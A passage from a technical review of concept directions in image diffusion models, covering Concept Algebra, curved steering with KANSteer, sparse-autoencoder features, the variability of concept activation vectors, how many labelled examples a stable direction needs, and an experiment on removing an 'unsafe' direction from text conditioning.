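When two prompts differ only in $Z$, such as "a man" and "a woman", subtracting one score from the other cancels $s_W$ and $s_r$ and leaves a difference that depends only on $Z$. These differences span the subspace for $Z$. If $Z$ has $L$ possible values, the subspace has at most $L-1$ dimensions, so the subspace for a concept with two values is a single line. A style made up of colour, brushwork and texture, with four values each, has 64 combinations, but its subspace has at most $3+3+3=9$ dimensions if the three features are also separable.

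To edit an image, Wang and colleagues replace only the part of the score in this subspace. With $P$ as the projection onto it, the new score is

$$s_{\text{edit}}=(I-P)\,s_{\text{orig}}+P\,s_{\text{new}}$$

The result is weaker than the claim that a concept has one fixed direction. The subspace depends on $y$, so Wang and colleagues recompute it for every noisy image at every step. The result also requires separability at every noise level. Even then, the subspaces of different concepts need not be perpendicular. Suppose an image has two pixels, where the first shows $Z$ and the sum of both shows $W$. This image is causally separable, but the subspaces lie along $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so replacing everything along $(1,0)$ changes part of $W$. Wang and colleagues leave open how their result relates to the U-Net's bottleneck.

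### Tests of Concept Algebra

Wang and colleagues show example pictures in which Concept Algebra, applied to Stable Diffusion, turned dogs into cats and smiling people into gloomy ones. For a harder test, they combined styles and subjects that rarely occur together, seven of each, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. Ten people compared the results with reference images for the style and the subject. They preferred Concept Algebra in 47.6% of cases, a direct prompt in 16.2%, and adding the style's score without projection in 16.4%. In the remaining 19.8%, they found all three bad. The projection seems to help, since it is the main difference between Concept Algebra and simply adding scores.

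For example, when the prompt was "a portrait of a king", using "male" as a negative prompt left the king male and changed other features of the picture, while Concept Algebra with "female" succeeded in suppressing "male".

Wang and colleagues averaged the scores for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse" to get the midpoint along the direction for sex, and the model drew androgynous people. The average of two scores is the score of a distribution proportional to $\sqrt{p_1p_2}$, which gives more weight to images that are plausible under both prompts. For portraits of mathematicians, the researchers instead used the score for "a person", and the model drew some men and some women.

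They also tested a case where the premise fails. They computed a direction for sex from the prompts "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass", and it did not make a generated nurse male. The theory predicts this failure, but this is only one example.

The method is slow because at each step the network has to process every prompt that defines the subspace. Wang and colleagues used 28 styles for one subspace, which requires about 30 predictions per step instead of the usual two.

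### Difficulties with food

Whether two concepts are separable is often unclear in practice. In *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) built a subspace for regional cuisines and projected the model's outputs for many combinations of cuisine and ingredient onto it. If cuisine and ingredient don't interfere, the projected vectors for each cuisine should form a tight group whatever the ingredient. Zeng, Chen and Wong measured this grouping with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each vector is much closer to its own group than to the others. They then subtracted each ingredient's average, rescaled by its spread and measured again. A large rise in the score means that the ingredient had been affecting the vectors' positions.

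| Prompts | Silhouette score before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "[ingredient] in [region] cuisine" | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| "food in [region] cuisine made with [ingredient]" | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Dishes with strong regional ties, such as sushi and tacos | −0.17 | 0.54 |
| Cooking techniques instead of regions | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The first two rows use the same ingredients and regions, so the wording alone changed how well the concepts separated. Zeng and colleagues interpret a large rise as a sign of limited causal separability. However, overlapping subspaces could produce the same pattern even if the concepts were perfectly separable. Each ingredient would then add a constant shift, which subtracting that ingredient's average would remove. The edit goes wrong under either explanation. The problem with the cooking techniques was instead that their groups were indistinct from the start and the images hardly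 varied.

The pictures show further failures. Edits towards "boiled" or "poached" often changed the surroundings but not the food, and edits towards Asian cuisine added chopsticks and bowls of rice. Bread in Japanese cuisine became sushi with a bread-like crust, and chicken as fast food became a burger in the shape of a chicken. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the network's output may represent texture more than meaning. They also suggest that the failures may come from using only one prompt for each region, which can reduce Japanese cuisine to sushi. Using such a direction to suppress a cuisine could remove the chopsticks and leave the dish.

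### Curved paths between attributes

Butt and colleagues tested whether the intermediate stages of a concept in diffusion transformers lie on the line between its extremes. For each of ten concepts, they wrote five prompts that differ in a single phrase, which for hair was "straight", "slightly wavy", "wavy", "curly" or "coily". They generated all five images from the same starting noise in Flux.1 schnell and recorded what block 18, the last one with separate text and image streams, adds to the image tokens. When they set this addition to zero, the attribute disappeared from the image, so the model uses the addition to produce the attribute.

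They took the difference between the average activations for the first and last attributes as the straight direction. For each intermediate attribute, they then computed $\rho$, the fraction of its displacement from the first attribute that is perpendicular to this direction. $\rho$ is 0 when the displacement lies along the direction and 1 when it is perpendicular. After a correction for noise in the averages, $\rho$ was above 0.4 for every intermediate attribute and usually above 0.7.

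The bend is large, though perhaps smaller than the paper suggests. The paper interprets $\rho=0.7$ to mean that at most 30% of the displacement follows the line. But if $\rho$ compares lengths, as its name "residual norm" implies, such a displacement is 44 degrees from the line, and its component along the line is 71% of its total length. Some of the concepts were also unlikely to follow a straight line. One runs from a caterpillar through a chrysalis to a butterfly, and a chrysalis doesn't look halfway between the two. But hair, beards and age vary by degree, and their intermediate stages were off the line too.

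Linear steering skipped these stages. As Butt and colleagues increased its strength, hair stayed straight and then suddenly became curly, and a young face became elderly without first looking middle-aged.

#### Steering along a curve

Their method, KANSteer, replaces the line with a curve. An encoder $e$ converts an activation vector $x$ into one number, its position along the concept, and a decoder $\gamma$ converts a position into a point in activation space. Steering by $\alpha$ gives

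$$x'=x+\gamma(e(x)+\alpha)-\gamma(e(x))$$

If $\gamma$ is a straight line, $\gamma(z)=c+zw$, the activations shift by $\alpha w$ for every image, as in ordinary steering. With the curve $\gamma(z)=(z,\,z^2)$, a step of 1 shifts them by $(1,\,1)$ from position 0 and by $(1,\,3)$ from position 1. KANSteer builds both functions from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which consist of learned functions of one variable. It fits them to the differences between the five attributes for the same starting noise, with a penalty that keeps the attributes in order.

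Fitting a concept took 800 starting noises, or 4,000 images. Butt and colleagues left out about 1% of the positions in each image, where the activation vectors were longest. These vectors were 120 to 160 times as long as the median and would have made up about 99% of the squared error, but removing them did not visibly change the picture.

The table gives averages over the concepts, with linear steering first and KANSteer second. FID compares the steered images with images made directly from the five prompts.

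| Model | Change matches the text (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | Displacement left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1 schnell, one step | 0.108 → 0.170 | 47.9 → 28.6 | 62% → 47% |
| Flux.1 schnell, four steps | 0.086 → 0.149 | 38.2 → 28.3 | 49% → 45% |
| Flux.1 dev | 0.053 → 0.110 | 46.7 → 33.8 | 54% → 48% |
| Flux.1 schnell, fitted to the first three attributes only | 0.050 → 0.110 | 89.1 → 61.7 | 69% → 55% |

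Butt and colleagues fitted the curve on one-step activations and used it unchanged in the four-step and 50-step models. The last row shows that the curve also predicted stages outside the fitted range better than a line did. For hair, a curve fitted only as far as "wavy" still produced curly and coily hair at higher strengths.

The curve improves on the line but still leaves almost half of the displacement unexplained. The fitted curve is also mostly straight. The best line accounts for about 75% of its variation for hair and 86% for facial expressions, and for more over shorter stretches. Linear steering did better than the curve on some attributes. For autumn in the one-step model, the change it produced matched the text more closely (0.155 against 0.098). Butt and colleagues conclude that linearity is a local approximation, which fits these figures.

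For suppression, the sudden jump makes it harder to choose the strength. A moderate shift that has no effect doesn't prove that the direction is wrong, because a slightly larger one might remove the concept completely. Suppression doesn't require realistic intermediate stages, though. The experiments tested steering only from the first attribute towards the last, so they added beards but didn't remove them.

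### Removing an "unsafe" direction from the text

Removing a concept's direction may also fail to remove the concept. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a text-to-image model on 7.85 million images after removing every image that a classifier labeled unsafe. The model still produced unsafe images for 16.6% of their test prompts, nine tenths of which were adversarial. To test whether the text encoder was responsible, they averaged its output over the tokens of 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts, and took the difference between the two means as the "unsafe" direction. They then projected this direction out of the text conditioning, which is the encoder output passed to the denoising network, and generated 16 images for each of 256 prompts.

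| Text conditioning | Unsafe images (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15.58% ± 1.11 |
| "Unsafe" direction removed | 16.82% ± 1.15 |
| Random direction removed | 15.43% ± 1.11 |

Removing the direction did not reduce the number of unsafe images. The number rose slightly, but this could be chance, especially since the intervals were calculated as if all 4,096 images were independent, although they come from only 256 prompts.

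The projection gives the safe and unsafe prompts the same mean embedding. The theorem behind LEACE implies that no linear classifier could then learn to tell from the averaged embeddings which of those 800 prompts were unsafe. The model still produced as many unsafe images as before, so it did not depend on this direction. It may have used differences between individual tokens that averaging can hide, as SHIFT's results for Snoopy suggest.

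The test used a direction in the text conditioning and removed nothing from the denoising network's own activations, so it doesn't refute the linear representation hypothesis for that network. It also used a single direction for "unsafe" content, although the prompts covered nine categories, including nudity, weapons and cruelty to animals. Each category could have its own direction, in which case removing a single average would remove only part of each.

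Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the denoising network itself produces the remaining unsafe images, possibly by combining harmless elements. But the text encoder also affects how many images are unsafe. The share was 14.7% when they trained the model with CLIP and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to weaken inappropriate content.

### Several features in place of one direction

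Sparse autoencoders keep the idea that concepts add up linearly but don't assume that each concept with a name has exactly one direction. They approximate an activation vector as

$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_i z_i f_i$$

where each feature $f_i$ is a learned direction and most of the coefficients $z_i$ are zero. Training minimises the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and needs no labels. There are many more features than channels, and several of them can belong to the same concept.

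#### Features at different timesteps

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained such autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each had 5,120 features for 1,280 channels, with at most 10 or 20 active at each image position. They trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of generation, and for three blocks of the U-Net. To label the features, they used vision models to outline the objects in 40,000 generated images, and gave a feature an object's name if the area where the feature was active overlapped the object enough.

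With these labels, they predicted where each object in a prompt would appear. At the first step, the predicted and actual regions in the bottleneck already had an average intersection over union of about 0.26, although the model's own prediction of the image showed nothing recognisable. Accuracy levelled off by the middle of generation.

They then edited the bottleneck at each stage. To move an object, they strengthened every feature with the object's name in one quarter of the image and weakened those features elsewhere. To change the style, they added a feature such as "cartoon" or "painting" everywhere. The last column shows how much the style edit changed the picture (LPIPS, where 0 means no visible change).

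| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit succeeded | Change in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| End | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

The object would land in the chosen quarter 25% of the time by chance, so the layout was nearly fixed by the middle stage. Tinaz and colleagues counted any rise in CLIP similarity as a success, so the success rates for style are less impressive than they look. The average rise was 0.021 at the middle stage and at most 0.007 at the other stages. Early style edits rearranged the whole picture without giving it the intended style.

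The best time to steer therefore depends on the concept. SHIFT could use one vector for all timesteps because steering in the early steps produced most of the effect, but a style may need a vector that is accurate in later steps. The experiment doesn't measure how far a concept's direction turns during generation, because separately trained autoencoders have different features.

Training one autoencoder on activations from 200,000 prompts took 20 minutes to an hour on one graphics card. The bottleneck autoencoders for prompted generation explained only 50% to 63% of the variation in the activations, so part of a concept could be in the variation they missed.

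#### Linking features to labels

A feature that an autoencoder finds without labels may not match any concept people have a name for. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) first trains a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on the bottleneck of a face model, then links its features to named concepts. For each concept, it uses 1,000 photographs and a pair of descriptions, such as "face" and "smiling face", to learn a linear map from the features to a shift in h-space. The features with the largest weights in this map represent the concept.

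He and colleagues trained linear SVMs on these features alone. An SVM using only the top feature for smiling recognised smiles with 67.1% accuracy, and one using the top 16 reached 99.3%. For "young" and "big nose", 16 features gave only 85.5% and 81.8%. Steering, however, was most precise with one feature, and adding more changed other attributes as well. The number of directions needed to recognise a concept can therefore differ from the number needed to change it without affecting other attributes.

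The CASL paper compares edits using one CASL feature with edits using BoundaryDiffusion's classifier boundaries and Asyrp. It measures them by the editing precision ratio, which is the average change in the target attribute divided by the average change in all the others, as measured by an attribute classifier.

| Attribute | BoundaryDiffusion | Asyrp | CASL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 1.23 | 3.20 | 4.47 |
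| Big nose | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Young | 1.41 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Beard | 1.17 | 1.74 | 2.16 |
| Blond hair | 0.88 | 1.17 | 1.39 |

Each figure comes from only 32 images, and individual results varied widely. The ranking also depends on the attribute classifier. With two of the three alternative classifiers that He and colleagues tried, Asyrp was more precise than CASL for smiles. CASL's lead over BoundaryDiffusion is more consistent, appearing in 19 of the 20 combinations of attribute and classifier. But it doesn't prove that sparse features are better than a classifier's normal vector, because CASL steered throughout the first half of generation, while BoundaryDiffusion edited at timestep 500. All five edits also added an attribute, so they don't test suppression.

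CASL's autoencoder took about six hours to train on one A100 graphics card, and each concept then took a few minutes. BoundaryDiffusion needs far less compute, so CASL makes most sense for someone who wants to study many concepts in the same model.

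## How many labelled examples a reliable direction needs

Zhu and colleagues found a usable smile direction with about 100 photographs. Li and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each concept, and MidSteer used 50,000 samples to estimate its covariance matrix. How many examples are enough depends on what "reliable" means. It can mean that a classifier recognises the concept in new images, that a new set of examples gives nearly the same direction, or that shifting activations along the direction changes new images as intended.

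In a layer with tens of thousands of activations, ten labelled examples with the concept and ten without can be enough to predict accurately whether the concept is present, but finding a stable direction may take thousands.

### The sampling error of a mean difference

Suppose that a layer has $d$ activations and that, among images of the same class, each activation varies independently with standard deviation $s$. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the class averages and $D$ its length. With $n$ examples per class, each estimated average has an error with variance $s^2/n$ in every entry. Subtracting one average from the other adds the variances, so the estimated direction is

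$$\hat v=\delta+e,\qquad \text{average of }\lVert e\rVert^2=\frac{2s^2d}{n}$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random error $e$ is almost perpendicular to $\delta$. By Pythagoras, the squared length of $\hat v$ is then about $D^2+2s^2d/n$, and its cosine similarity to the true direction is

$$c\approx\frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2+2s^2d/n}}$$

Two estimates from separate sets of examples share $\delta$ but have unrelated errors, so their dot product is about $D^2$. Dividing by the product of their lengths gives a cosine similarity of about $c^2$.

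The bottleneck described earlier has $d=32{,}768$. With $s=1$ and an illustrative $D=20$, a typical activation differs between the classes by only 0.11 standard deviations. The accuracy column assumes Gaussian noise and a threshold halfway between the two estimated averages.

| Examples per class | Similarity to the true direction | Similarity between two fits | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
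| 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 99% |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.23 | almost 100% |
| 500 | 0.87 | 0.75 | almost 100% |
| 5,000 | 0.98 | 0.97 | almost 100% |

With 50 examples per class, the classifier makes fewer than one mistake in a million, yet a different 50 examples per class would give a very different vector. The noise in the classifier's score has a standard deviation of 1 along any unit vector, even a poorly estimated one. The class averages are $Dc$, or 9.7, apart along the estimated direction, so each is nearly five standard deviations from the threshold. Many different directions separate the classes this well, so accuracy can't be used to choose between them.

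When accuracy is below 100%, the fitted direction can be even further from the true one. If 50 examples per class gave 98% accuracy under the same assumptions, $D$ would be about 12.6. The fitted direction would have a similarity of 0.33 to the true direction, and two fitted directions would have a similarity of only 0.11 to each other.

Accuracy on the training images shows even less. It was perfect for all 148 concepts that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested.

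Solving the formula for $n$ gives the number of examples needed for a chosen similarity:

$$n\approx\frac{2s^2d}{D^2}\cdot\frac{c^2}{1-c^2}$$

In the example, a similarity of 0.9 takes about 700 images per class and 0.99 takes about 8,100. Halving $D$ quadruples both numbers. Clear-cut examples, such as the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring faces that Haas and colleagues used, should give a larger $D$ than a random selection and so need far fewer labels. But extreme examples may also differ in other ways. The broadest grins, for instance, may come mostly from one kind of portrait.

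Averaging the activations over positions can also help. If the concept adds the same change at all 64 positions of the bottleneck, averaging lowers $d$ to 512, $s$ to 1/8 and $D$ to 2.5. This raises the similarity with 50 examples per class from 0.48 to 0.98. But if the concept changes only one position, $D$ falls to 0.31 and the similarity stays at 0.48. Averaging therefore helps more with concepts that affect the whole image, such as a style, than with local ones, such as a smile.

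### Correlated noise and paired examples

In real activations, neighbouring positions in the grid tend to vary together, and some activations vary much more than others. The formula for the average squared length of the error still holds if $s^2d$ is replaced with the total variance of the activations. But the error points mostly along the directions in which images differ most. For faces in h-space, these directions control attributes such as pose and gender, so the error can cause visible changes.

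Suppose half of all people are old and a researcher picks 50 smiling and 50 serious faces at random. The difference between the two groups' shares of old people has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The smile direction will therefore typically contain, by chance, about a tenth of the difference between old and young faces. With 10 faces in each group, it will contain about a fifth.

Paired examples, like those of CASteer and SHIFT, reduce this error, because much of the variation is the same in both images of a pair and cancels in the subtraction. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the paired activations within each class, the average squared error becomes

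$$\frac{2s^2d\,(1-\rho)}{n}$$

With $\rho=0.9$, 50 pairs estimate the direction as precisely as 500 unpaired images of each kind. This may explain why CASteer worked with as few as 50 pairs and SHIFT with as few as 20. But pairing can't remove a difference that appears in every pair. If adding "nudity" to a prompt always makes the lighting softer, the direction will include soft lighting.

### Edits with a noisy direction

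A direction with a similarity of only 0.48 to the true one may still be useful for editing, because subtracting $\hat v$ from an image's activations subtracts all of $\delta$ along with the error. With 50 examples per class, the error has a length of 36, almost twice that of $\delta$. It consists of 32,768 small changes, each about a fifth of an activation's standard deviation. An ordinary image's activations are already about 181 away from their class average, so the error hardly makes them unusual. If the later layers respond weakly to such scattered changes, the edit removes the smile and changes little else in the image.

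Larger multiples are riskier because large random shifts damage images, and subtracting $5\hat v$ moves each activation by a full standard deviation in a random direction. An estimate from few examples has a narrower range of safe strengths than one from many. The right strength also depends on the vector's length. If a researcher scales every direction to length 1, a shift of 10 moves the activations 4.8 along the true direction with 50 examples per class and 9.8 with 5,000. The noisier direction will look weaker, even if it would work at a higher strength.

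Removing a projection is more sensitive to sampling error than subtracting a fixed vector. Let $u$ be the estimated direction scaled to length 1. The component along $u$ captures only a fraction $c$ of the concept, and only a fraction $c$ of what is then subtracted along $u$ lies in the true direction, so the projection removes a fraction $c^2$ of the concept's true component. In the example, this is 23% with 50 examples per class, 75% with 500 and 97% with 5,000. Even a reflection, which subtracts the projection twice, removes only 47% with 50 examples per class. A direction that can weaken a smile through a fixed shift may therefore be too inaccurate to erase it with a projection.

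### How much concept activation vectors vary

The calculation above treats both groups of images as new random samples. In TCAV, a researcher usually has a small set of concept images and draws the comparison images at random from a large collection. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, therefore keep the concept images fixed and study how the CAV changes with the random images as their number, $N$, grows. This fits common practice, because a typical concept in Broden, a widely used labelled collection, has about 50 examples, while random images are easy to obtain.

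They measure variability by adding up the variances of the CAV's entries over repeated fits. For a mean difference, the variability is exactly the total variance of the random images' activations divided by $N$. For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, they prove that the weight vector $\beta_N$ satisfies

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N-\beta_\infty)\;\to\;\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma_\beta)$$

as $N$ grows. The vector varies around a limit $\beta_\infty$ like a Gaussian variable whose variance shrinks as $1/N$. Ten times as many random images reduce the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. The proof assumes that the vector approaches a limit and establishes how fast it does so. They derive the same rate for linear classifiers trained with the SVM's loss.

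The experiments varied $N$ from 10 to 300. At each value, 50 CAVs were computed from different random samples, and the procedure was repeated ten times. Curves of the form $a/N+b$ were then fitted to the variability. The table gives the values of these curves for an early layer of ResNet-50, averaged over the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted".

| Method | Variability at $N=10$ | Variability at $N=300$ | Reduction |
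|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| Linear SVM | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |

A pure $1/N$ rule would give a 30-fold reduction. The mean difference comes fairly close, but more random images hardly helped the SVM. Its curve levels off at 0.49, so something other than the number of random images must limit its stability in this range, possibly the randomness of the training procedure. Wenkmann and Garreau describe the $1/N$ decline as universal, which is more consistent with their theory than with the SVM result.

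A CAV can be stable across random images and still be inaccurate, because every fit uses the same concept images. In the earlier numerical example, 50 fixed concept images and an unlimited supply of random ones would give the same mean difference every time. Its similarity to the true direction would be only 0.62, because the sampling error of the 50 concept images remains. In a separate experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau found that using more concept examples also made CAVs more stable, but they point out that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

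#### Scores that count signs

In many of the experiments, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then stopped falling, even though the CAV kept getting more stable. The two behave differently because the score only counts how many images have a positive sensitivity to the concept.

Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to images whose sensitivity is close to zero. Suppose that 80 of 100 zebra pictures clearly have positive sensitivity and that the other 20 would have a sensitivity of exactly zero with a perfect CAV. Any tiny error in the CAV decides the sign for these 20. If the pictures are similar, they tend to change sign together, and the score jumps between 0.8 and 1. More random images make the error smaller, but even a very small error still decides the sign for these 20 pictures.

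Averaging the scores of $s$ independent runs divides the variance by $s$. For a fixed number of random images, Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several moderately sized runs for TCAV scores. For steering, they recommend a mean difference computed with as many random images as possible. A similar problem can affect tests of suppression that count the images a detector flags, because a very small change in the direction can move images near the detector's threshold across it.

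The experiments covered image classifiers, CLIP, two text models, a network that predicts income, and LLaVA, which answers questions about images. They did not include diffusion models or steering, so the recommendation for steering is based only on how stable the vectors are.

### Experiments with diffusion models

#### Smiles in h-space and in the starting noise

Haas and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the number of examples needed in a diffusion model. They computed smile directions as mean differences from 1, 25, 50 and 200 pairs of smiling and non-smiling faces, both in h-space and in the starting noise $x_T$, and used DDIM to generate the edited faces. The h-space edit settled after a few examples, while a similar result in the starting noise required more than 200.

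The formula helps explain the difference, because the entries of the starting noise really are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. For a 256 × 256 colour image, the starting noise has 196,608 entries. Suppose that smiling faces make up half of all generated faces. Even if the smile depended on a single direction in the starting noise, the two class averages could be at most 1.6 apart. Reaching a similarity of 0.5 to the true direction would then take about 51,000 examples per class. Using only the most and least smiling 1% of faces could increase the distance to 5.3, but this would still take about 4,600 examples per class. The bottleneck has fewer activations, and because the network has already extracted features from the noisy image there, the two classes can be much farther apart relative to the noise.

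The evidence for h-space is a set of example pictures for one attribute, in a model trained on aligned faces. The edit looked much the same with more examples, but the vector may still have been changing. Haas and colleagues also took the difference between the activations of one smiling person and one non-smiling person, and added a fifth of it to the activations of a third face, which then smiled. A vector from one pair must contain much more than the smile, so this result supports the idea that the later layers can tolerate a lot of error in the direction.

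#### About 100 images for an SVM

Zhu and colleagues' figure of about 100 images is a practical observation, and their main experiments don't compare sets of different sizes. Their classifier's high accuracy in h-space doesn't show that 100 images are enough either, for the reason given above. Their edits are better evidence that 100 can be enough, at least for smiles in portraits.

*Facial Attribute Editing with Diffusion Models using Data-Efficient SVMs* (2025) notes that existing methods give no clear guidance on how many images an SVM needs or how to choose them. It progressively reduces the number of training images and evaluates the edited faces for quality, preservation of the person's identity and consistency of the attribute. It then derives a practical minimum for SVM training and criteria for keeping an edit specific to one attribute. Measuring classifier accuracy can't replace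 this direct evaluation of the edits. The minimum for faces may be too low for concepts that vary more in appearance.

#### Optimised vectors for gender

Li and colleagues varied the number of generated images they used to optimise their h-space vectors for gender, then measured how evenly the steered model depicted men and women across professions. The results improved up to about 200 images and changed little after that.

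Two hundred images can be enough to learn this vector, even though it has 81,920 entries. Training reuses each image with fresh noise, and the loss depends only on the network's predictions, so errors in the vector that don't affect the later layers don't matter. The measure of balance is also fairly coarse. Once adding the "female" vector reliably produces a woman, a more accurate vector can't improve the balance much, although it might change less of the rest of the picture.

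#### Directions without labels

Dalva and Yanardag (2023), in *NoiseCLR*, learn directions for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from unlabelled images, without training a classifier. Each direction is a learned input that takes the place of a text prompt. To see what direction $k$ does to a noisy image $x_t$, they compare the predicted noise with this input and with an empty prompt $\varnothing$:

$$\Delta\epsilon_k=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,d_k)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)$$

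Training gives each direction a similar effect across images and a different effect from the other directions. A person then looks at the edits and names the directions.

Dalva and Yanardag trained 100 directions on 10, 100 and 1,000 portraits from the FFHQ collection. Ten portraits were enough to find directions, but the edits were coarser. The directions from 100 and 1,000 portraits were the same. They attribute the coarser edits to having too few comparisons to keep 100 directions distinct, since ten images form 45 pairs and 100 images form 4,950.

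The comparison suggests that a hundred varied portraits contain enough information to find common facial attributes in a model that has already learned them. It doesn't show how many labelled images a classifier needs, because it relies on example pictures and the directions are inputs to the model rather than vectors in the model's activations.

Results in these experiments levelled off at 100 or 200 images. This is compatible with the formula's much larger numbers, because all the experiments judged the edits, which can stop improving long before the vector stops changing. The experiments mostly tested facial attributes, which are easy to label and tend to appear in the same part of the picture. None compared set sizes for removing nudity, violence or an artist's style.

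### Quantity, variety and balance

More examples reduce random error but leave a systematic imbalance unchanged. In the earlier example with glasses and age, the mean difference for glasses contained 0.4 times the change for old age. If glasses and old age each change the activations by a vector of length 20, and these vectors are perpendicular, the age component has a length of 8 however many images are used. In the numerical example for the bottleneck, the random error has a length of 36 with 50 images per class, 11 with 500 and 3.6 with 5,000. It becomes smaller than the age component at about 1,000 images per class.

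With 5,000 images per class, two fits would have a similarity of 0.97, and both would make people look older. Even with unlimited images, the fitted direction would have a similarity of 0.93 to the true glasses direction, and a shift that added glasses would also add 40% of the change from young to old. The later layers are likely to respond much more strongly to this change than to scattered random errors, so balancing the groups by age can be worthwhile even with 50 images. Balancing also removes the age difference that arises by chance in small samples.

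Variety matters because images from the same prompt aren't independent examples. Let $m$ be the number of images per prompt and $\tau$ the correlation between the activations of images from the same prompt. For estimating a class average over many possible prompts, $n$ images are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,\tau}$$

independent ones. With $\tau=0.1$, 1,000 images from 10 prompts are worth about 92, and 1,000 images from 100 prompts are worth about 526. The same reasoning applies to image positions and timesteps. A grid of 64 positions at 50 timesteps gives 3,200 activation vectors per image, but they all come from one picture with one label.

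In a test by Li and colleagues, varying the prompts helped less than this calculation might suggest. They kept the total at 1,000 images and learned gender vectors from prompts about up to 30 professions, such as "a female firefighter". Using a single profession worked worse than using the general prompt "a person". Adding more professions improved the results slightly, but less than adding images did in their other test. Pictures of "a person" may already vary so much that different wording adds little. Nudity or violence can look very different from one scene to another, so varied prompts could matter more for those concepts.

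The source of the images can also limit the directions learned from them. When Dalva and Yanardag replaced their 100 real portraits with 100 generated from a single prompt, they found only eight directions, including age, gender and moustache. They suspect that flaws in the generated faces, such as crooked teeth, interfered with learning. Li and colleagues also learned vectors from the 202,000 photographs in CelebA. Most of the faces in CelebA are centred, so the vectors for attributes such as "smile" and "glasses" encoded a centred face as well as the attribute, and changed more of the picture than intended.

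Differences between image collections can also change a direction more than sampling error within each collection does. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier research in which CAVs for the same concept, trained on different collections, sometimes had low cosine similarity. Refitting a direction many times on one collection would not reveal this problem.

### Checking a direction

The number of labelled examples a reliable direction needs varies with the concept and layer, but a researcher can estimate whether a set is large enough by splitting it.

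1. Divide the examples into two halves, keeping all images from the same prompt or photographed person in the same half. Otherwise the halves share more than the concept, and their agreement will look too good.
2. Compute a direction from each half and the cosine similarity $r$ between the two. Repeat this with several random splits and average the results.
3. Estimate the similarity between the direction from all the examples and the direction that unlimited data of the same kind would give:

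$$c_{\text{full}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

4. Repeat the comparison with shuffled labels. With independent noise, two unrelated directions at the bottleneck would typically have a similarity within about 0.01 of zero, but correlated activations can produce larger values by chance.
5. Apply the directions from both halves to the same new prompts, with the same starting noise and at several strengths. Include prompts that don't involve the concept, and compare the removal of the concept as well as the side effects.

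With 50 examples per class in the numerical example, each half has 25 and $r$ is about 0.13. The formula then gives a $c_{\text{full}}$ of 0.48, matching the direct calculation. Psychologists use the same formula to estimate the reliability of a whole questionnaire from its two halves. For a mean difference, $c_{\text{full}}^2$ also estimates how much of the concept a projection would remove, if the examples are unbiased. The formula is less exact for an SVM, because its error may not shrink in proportion to the number of examples.

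Random halves of a labelled set share any imbalance in it, so a further split should follow a likely source of bias. For nudity, a researcher could compute one direction from indoor scenes and another from outdoor scenes. If the directions from random halves are similar but these two aren't, more images of the same kind won't help. The set needs a better mix of scenes, or the concept may not have a single direction.

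If the vectors from the two halves have low similarity but both remove the concept from new images without other visible changes, they probably differ in directions that have little effect on the later layers. The direction is then usable at the strengths tested, even though it isn't stable. If the two vectors are very similar but neither changes the image, more examples are unlikely to help, and it is worth trying a different layer, timestep or way of computing the direction.

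## How often the diffusion model saw the concept in training

More labelled examples make the direction more precise, but they can't add a concept that the diffusion model never learned to draw, because they train only the classifier. The diffusion model learned earlier from a far larger set, about 2.3 billion captioned images for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and that set determines whether a shift along the direction can change the concept in the image.

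A network computes activations for any image, including images of things it can't generate. If a model had never seen a beaker in training, photographs of beakers and mugs would still produce different activations because their outlines differ, and a classifier could learn to tell them apart. But the model's later layers would never have learned to turn that difference into a beaker, so shifting the activations along the classifier's normal vector might distort a mug or do nothing.

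Three faults in the diffusion model's training set can leave a concept without a usable direction. If the concept is rare, few weight updates concern it. If the captions leave it out, training does less to make the model represent it separately from the rest of the image. And if two concepts always occur together, one internal signal can stand for both. Suppose every blue shape in the training images is a circle and every circle is blue. A single activation for "blue circle" then reduces the training error as much as separate activations for "blue" and "circle" would, and changing that activation changes both colour and shape. Better labels for the classifier wouldn't separate the two concepts.

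### An experiment with coloured shapes

Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh tested all three faults in small models they trained from scratch (*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, 2025). Each training image is 64 × 64 pixels and shows two shapes on a black background, one partly covering the other. Each has a caption such as "a red triangle behind a green square". The shapes are circles, triangles or squares, in two different colours chosen from red, green and blue. This gives 54 combinations, with 1,000 images of each. The U-Net has 3.7 million weights.

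They define the reachability of a combination as the share of generated images in which both objects have the correct colour and shape. Picking a combination at random would score about 2%. They averaged the results over four models trained from different random starts.

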